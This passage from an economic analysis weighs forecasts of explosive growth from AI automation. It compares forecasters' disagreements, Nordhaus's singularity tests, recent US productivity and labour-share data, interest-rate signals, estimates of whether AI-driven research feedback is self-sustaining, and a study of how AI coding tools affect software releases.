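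We also shouldn't treat these estimates as a broad sample of economists' opinions, because they come from a small, connected group. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson and Clancy and helped pay for both Erdil and Besiroglu's review and the 2026 survey. These ties didn't produce agreement, as Clancy's low estimate shows.

### Disagreement about automation and about what follows it

Two people can give different probabilities of explosive growth because they disagree about when AI will be able to replace workers, or about what will happen once it can. The next table separates these two disagreements. Clancy gave no probability that such AI will arrive, so we combined his estimate of the chance of explosive growth if it does with Besiroglu's probability that it will.

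| Forecaster | Chance that the AI arrives | Chance of explosive growth if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 45% by 2080 | 60% | 27% |
| Besiroglu in 2023 | 80% this century | 65% | 52% |
| Clancy, using Besiroglu's chance of arrival | 80% this century | 10% to 20% | 8% to 16% |

Davidson and Besiroglu disagree mostly about automation. If Davidson had used Besiroglu's 80% for automation instead of 45%, his result would be 48%. The 45% is from 2021 and is probably more outdated than the 60%, because AI has advanced a great deal since then, but no one has observed an automated economy.

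Besiroglu and Clancy disagree about what comes next. Clancy explains his position with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose that inventing new technology requires completing many tasks, none of which can be skipped. Ideas get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more hours of work every year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who did them can move to the remaining tasks, which then have about 1% more workers. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. A century of automation can therefore coincide with steady growth, and growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

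Besiroglu agrees that one of these is probably necessary but thinks AI would bring it about. Earlier machines replaced small parts of production, and firms had to reorganise around each one. AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, and companies could add more of it by buying more computing power. Besiroglu expects at most a few decades between having enough computing power to automate 20% of tasks and having enough for 90%.

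Clancy replies that the computing power used to train AI had already grown enormously in the previous decade without speeding up economic growth. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI even after it can do the work. AI might have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice does, because the data it needs only become available at that pace. Crops take time to grow, new drugs need trials, and many professions require a licence. Some of the new intelligence would also be used in contests that add little to output, such as rival advertising campaigns.

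Besiroglu thinks people could avoid many of these delays. A company could launch a hundred rocket designs at about the same time, instead of launching one, learning from the explosion and trying again a year later. Clancy finds such answers speculative and doubts that enough of them would be right. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considers any probability from 25% to 75% a reasonable response to the evidence.

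Part of their disagreement is therefore still about automation, specifically how quickly firms would use the AI. A probability "given AI that can do most tasks" assumes that the AI exists but doesn't specify how quickly firms use it. With the earlier illustrative inputs of 90% from the model and 10% from the fallback, Besiroglu's 65% would correspond to a trust in the model of about 0.7, and 15%, the middle of Clancy's range, would correspond to about 0.06.

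Someone can also expect automation to come late and still be confident about its effects. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and Besiroglu later expected advanced AI in 2045 or after but were convinced that explosive growth would follow. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a financial interest in the idea. In an episode of the Epoch AI podcast, some of the dates that Erdil and a colleague expected for milestones such as sustained growth of more than 5% a year differed by a factor of two or three, which is mainly a disagreement about timing.

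The 2026 survey measured the two kinds of disagreement in a larger group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 ordinary Americans. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above official forecasts. Economists on average gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be at least moderate, so they weren't just assuming that AI would stall.

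In the survey's rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. For that scenario, the experts' central forecast for US growth in 2050 was only around 4%, and the economists' was 3.5%. A forecaster who thought explosive growth would probably be under way by then would have given a higher figure. But a central forecast of 4% is compatible with a 10% or 20% chance of explosive growth. The scenario also stops short of full automation, and automating the last few tasks could turn fast growth into explosive growth.

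Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. The economists made fairly similar forecasts until they were asked to assume rapid progress, when their forecasts diverged. More accurate predictions of AI's abilities would therefore settle only the smaller part of the disagreement.

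## Early measurements that could test the models

The models derive 30% growth from simpler claims, some of which researchers can already check. AI has to speed up research, gains on individual tasks have to raise total output, and machines have to substitute for workers closely enough that capital receives a growing share of income. If one of these claims proves false as AI takes on more work, confidence in the models should fall long before the economy is fully automated.

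How much a result should change our trust depends on how differently the models and their rivals predicted it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the model is sound / chance of the result if it is not)

Suppose our trust in an explosive-growth model is 0.6, which means the odds that it is sound are 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). While people do most of the work, ordinary growth might have a 95% chance if the model is sound and a 100% chance if its rivals are right. Observing ordinary growth would then lower trust only to 0.59. If machines did 95% of all tasks, those chances might instead be 20% and 90%, and the same observation would lower trust to 0.25.

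These numbers are illustrative, but the weak-link arithmetic supports the first pair. In the earlier example, machines took over 1% of tasks a year, yet growth averaged only 2.8% during the first 50 years, so a null result is weak evidence while automation is partial.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus drafted a set of tests for the United States in 2015 and later revised them. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, starts from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, capital's share of income falls towards zero, and better computers eventually stop mattering for growth. If it is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%, and growth approaches

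growth rate = h + s × (Y/K)

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the fraction of output people save, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. (This ignores wear.) Because Y/K itself rises by h each year, the growth rate keeps rising too, though output stays finite at every date.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth stayed ordinary for decades and exploded after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year, his threshold for a "singularity", at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%. A rise in capital's share could therefore be an early sign of explosive growth while growth still looks normal.

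| What Nordhaus measured | What an approaching singularity would look like | What he found in US data | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to call | Ambiguous |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
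| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, but computers' part had recently fallen | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss gains from computers | No broad rise | Negative |

He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. In data on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012, consumers shifted slightly away from such goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

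Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two positive tests implied that it was far away, since capital's share would reach 80% only around 2100 if it kept rising at its recent pace. He calls such projections primitive, and they assume a steady rise even though he was testing the hypothesis that change will speed up. The elasticity could also be quite different under full automation.

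### What newer national figures show

Productivity growth has recovered since Nordhaus wrote, but it isn't accelerating. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.1% over the year to that quarter. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–2019 but close to the Bureau's figure of 2.1% for the average since 1947. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish news report on the same release, gives revised annual figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so annual growth has slowed recently.

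Growth in a single quarter is very weak evidence for or against the models. The Bureau first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later raised its estimate to 2.1%. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* advises caution with quarterly figures because they often swing widely. We would have more reason to trust the models if growth stayed well above 3% for several years across many industries and rose as AI took on more tasks, and less reason if it stayed near 2% after machines had taken over most tasks.

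Capital's share has kept rising, as Nordhaus's model would predict if a singularity were approaching. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. The remaining 47% is roughly capital's share as Nordhaus defined it. If that share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate he used, we calculate that it would reach 80% in about 2096, close to the date he calculated from data a decade older.

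However, labour's share began to fall long before the recent advances in AI, and GDN Online attributes the decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Stronger evidence for the models would be a faster rise in capital's share in the industries that used the most AI. If capital's share fell while machines improved quickly and took over many tasks, that would be evidence of bottlenecks, because income would be going to whatever the machines could not replace.

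#### Interest rates

Interest rates could reveal an expected acceleration before output does. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. A standard textbook rule for the interest rate after inflation is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% implies 31%.

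Uncertainty makes the signal much weaker. We applied the same rule to a 30-year bond whose buyers expect 2% growth but think its last ten years might bring 30% growth. A 20% chance of the faster growth raises the bond's yearly return by only about 0.7 percentage points, a 50% chance by 2 points, and certainty by 8 points. The effect is small because the bond's payment matters little to buyers who have become very rich, so its price depends mostly on the futures in which growth stays at 2%.

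Low long-term rates would therefore be good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but rates could easily be low even if investors gave it a one-in-five chance. Heavy borrowing by governments, or to build data centres, could also raise rates by 0.7 percentage points. Even a clear signal would only show what investors believe, so a rise in rates should increase our trust in the models only if investors know something that the modellers don't.

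### Whether AI research can sustain itself

Researchers can check the link from AI to research earlier, because AI companies already use AI to improve AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.

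The feedback has three steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the percentage response at each step and multiply:

strength of the loop = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

Progress accelerates if the result is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The return to research is the ratio λ/φ from the research equation, which was about 0.32 for the US economy. For AI they use 1, because algorithms and research effort have both been improving about threefold a year. (An algorithm improves threefold if it reaches the same capability with a third of the computing power.)

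The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many AI tests into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to that score. For the feedback loop's gain to reach 1, each extra point must increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

The best available figure is lower. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made programmers faster. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and its staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% a point, which by our calculation gives a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give a loop strength of only 0.28.

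The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, for which they list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. We recalculated the loop for each estimate, keeping the 9% and threefold yearly growth in research effort.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 |
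| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

Under the highest estimate, the loop is already self-sustaining. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, two members of the team call their numbers "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

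Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. We don't know that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. As one sign of this, they cite Anthropic's comparison of how well its models and its researchers choose the next step in a research project. Its models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and its April 2026 model did better 64% of the time. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. That shows how much researchers use AI, but not how much more they discover with it.

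There are also reasons to expect the early gains to fade. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI system that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested a similar idea using a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster, and each further 1% cost roughly $2,500. The Decoder reports that METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving the record, and that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, so the loop could exceed 1 for a while and then weaken.

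The test would be much better if AI companies published how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues also want randomised experiments in place of workers' own estimates. We should trust the research part of the growth models more if such data put the loop above 1 for several years, and less if capability scores kept rising while each new point added less to research than the last.

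A loop below 1 today is only weak evidence against the models, because people still do essential parts of the research. The response to each point should increase if AI takes over those parts. The calculation also leaves out the money AI earns, which companies can spend on more computing power. In a fuller version of the condition, the loops that run through spending would only have to add another 0.44. Explosive growth from cheap AI workers would not depend on the research loop.

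A feedback loop with a strength above 1 would not establish explosive growth either. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress might accelerate mainly on "narrow" tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without AI improving much at the rest of the economy's work.

### From more code to more software

Software is a good place to test whether gains on single tasks reach final output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a public record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately.

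The table shows how much developers produced at each stage after adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
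| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work still needed to review, combine and publish code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This is well below the 0.45 to 0.87 measured between capital and labour in the whole economy, though it measures a different kind of substitution.

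At that elasticity, even unlimited code would have a limited effect. If people's effort at the next stage stays fixed, that stage's output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which its output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. If θ is 0.5 the limit is 1.26 times, and if θ is 0.9 it is 2.15 times. This is the same as the earlier weak-link formula when people can't move between tasks. If programmers could move freely from writing code to checking it, that formula would give about 2.5 and 22 times instead. The size of the bottleneck therefore depends partly on how quickly people change what they do, and companies may need longer than the few years these data cover.

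Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly in Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of these marketplaces or in a fourth, SourceForge. The share of new apps that hardly anyone uses has gone up. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these apps are worse or whether people need time to discover them. If the apps are worse, better AI might solve the problem. If people don't want much more software, the problem is closer to the one raised earlier about who would consume the output of an automated economy.

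The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, and it covers the quality of what developers release only indirectly. A company that used AI to make an existing program more reliable, for example, might produce no additional releases.

We should expect roughly this gap between 180% and 30% while people control the last stages, so it does little to separate the explosive-growth models from their rivals. Measurements taken as AI takes over reviewing and publishing would be more informative. If releases and use then rose almost as fast as code, we should trust the models more. If they still hardly rose, there must be another bottleneck, and we should trust the models less. So far, agents that work alone seem to have added little to releases. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and supervised agents raised them by 20%, which already accounts for the 30%. But the agents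 that work alone mostly write code and submit it for people to review.

Other industries are further behind. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, partly because it revised its figures for hours worked.
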